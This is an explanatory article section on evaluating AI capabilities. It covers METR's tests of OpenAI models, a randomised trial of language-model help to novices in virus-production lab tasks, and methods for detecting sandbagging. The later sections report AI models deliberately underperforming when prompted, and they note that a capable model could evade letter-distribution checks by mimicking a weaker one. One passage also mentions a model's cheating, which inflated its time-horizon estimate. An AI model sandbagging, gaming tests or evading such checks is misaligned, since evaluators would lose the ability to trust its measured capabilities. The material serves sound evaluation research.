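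Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer gives them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for its agent software and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. During that evaluation, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version being tested, so METR based its report on results collected after the warning, except where it identified results as coming from an earlier version. An evaluator who had not been warned could have mistaken the bug's effects for the model's limits.

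### Ruling out hard tasks with easier ones

Some tasks are too long to test many times. METR gave versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed. Five failures on a project are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, so these results alone are weak evidence that the model cannot do such work. Its results on shorter tasks are more informative. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour and 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes, so it was unlikely to be reliable on projects more than seven times as long.

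If a dangerous project requires a particular step, evaluators can make a similar argument without fitting a curve. A model cannot complete the project more often than it completes the step:

P(whole project) ≤ P(required step)

This is true however the steps are related. If the model fails the step in all 300 independent trials, the upper bound of 1% on its success rate for that step also applies to the whole project.

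A failed baseline check makes a harder test uninformative about the harder skill, but it can still show that a model could not complete the whole task alone. If a model cannot read a train timetable, a researcher learns little about whether it can plan journeys, but does learn that it could not organise one by itself. For dangerous projects, the important question is often whether the model could do the whole task alone. This argument applies only if the failure is real in METR's sense and no person or other program could supply the missing step.

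The method also stops working once models pass most of the available tasks. METR projected from the trend in its tests that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and used 20 hours as a more cautious limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate in June was below that limit if cheating counted as failure and far above it otherwise, so it is hard to tell whether the projection held.

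### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, evaluators often want to know whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. People who succeed with access to a model might have succeeded without it, so evaluators have to compare success rates with and without access.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

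| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Given five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13, or 16.9%, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion describes the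 trial's observed result, but the data do not rule out a substantial increase.

An early sign of this floor effect came from a test of measuring small volumes of liquid, which participants had to pass before starting the main tasks. So few passed at first that the researchers relaxed the requirement on the second day. A larger pilot with real novices might have revealed the problem before the trial began.

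Afterwards, the researchers looked for effects in other ways. Their registered plans let readers see which analyses came first.

| Analysis | When the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core sequence | Before the trial | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| An exact test instead of an approximate one, because successes were rare | During the trial, before the analysts knew who was in which group | p = 0.759 |
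| Success on four separate tasks | Before the analysts knew the groups | No significant difference; the closest was growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059) |
| A statistical model that combines all five tasks | After the results | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Exploratory | The group with models was ahead at 21 |

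The combined model was a sensible response to a floor effect, because many more people completed single tasks than the whole sequence. It gives an 85.5% probability that language models help on a typical task, but its interval does not rule out zero benefit. If the team had not registered a primary outcome, it could have presented the estimate of 1.42 as the main result. The 21 steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had usually passed the earlier ones.

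Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on the cell-growing task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they consider each a distinct skill. A claim that models help with laboratory work in general would need that correction, as in Rubin's jelly bean example, and a p-value of 0.025 would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests.

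The null result also depends on how well novices used the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Models helped much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible because a person can find the right answer on a computer but lack the manual skill to carry it out. AI companies have also released stronger models since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

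### Models that may underperform on purpose

Elicitation is harder if the model deliberately underperforms on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. They have borrowed one way to detect it from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss.

On 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that knows nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. It has about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. A score of 50 does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, because a model that knows every answer could get the same score by deliberately answering half the questions wrong.

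*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small open models would score below chance when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. The registered gate required scores significantly below chance in at least three of 12 combinations of model and subject. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. The instruction had little effect on two models, while the third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F 58% of the time.

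As a positive control, Cacioli also told the models to pick the least likely answer. One scored as low as 2.4% and another 3.0%, so the test could detect a model avoiding right answers. But the models did not avoid them when asked more generally to do badly. Because the gate failed, Cacioli looked instead at which letters the models chose.

In a follow-up, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to work out the right answer and then avoid it. The model chose option I 99.9% of the time and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance, although it had scored 38.4% when answering honestly. An evaluator who saw only the 9.9% might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subjects.

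Checking how often the model picks each answer letter would have caught this case, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model is still using what it knows. Cacioli compared this check with another, which tested whether the model still did better on easier questions, and the two agreed in only three of six conditions. A more capable model might also evade the letter check by imitating both a weaker model's accuracy and its spread of letters (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026).

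Combining checks has worked better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested one check for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, and another for a change from the model's earlier ability. The pattern check caught 90% or more of the runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but only 35% of those in which it underperformed across the board. The check against earlier ability caught 84% of the across-the-board runs, and together the two checks caught 94–97% of sandbagging runs.

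These figures depend on having an honest record of the model's earlier ability, which evaluators may lack for a new model. The first check also raises false alarms on 10% of honest runs. If one run in 100 involved sandbagging and evaluators investigated every run that either check flagged, fewer than one in ten investigations would find sandbagging. In both this study and Cacioli's, the models were prompted to underperform, so the results may not carry over to a model that underperforms without being prompted to.

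Long agent tasks usually have no chance level to compare with, so evaluators look for other signs of sandbagging. METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign of it, but acknowledged having no good way to rule it out. In an earlier test, METR's automatic monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on correct solutions to stop it from holding back. But *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that this can fail if there are too few examples, or if the model does the task best by a method unlike the human solutions it is learning to copy. METR's guidelines suggest testing the whole elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. If the evaluators cannot recover that model's full ability without the password, they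 should not trust a null result from the same procedure on a model that might be hiding its abilities.
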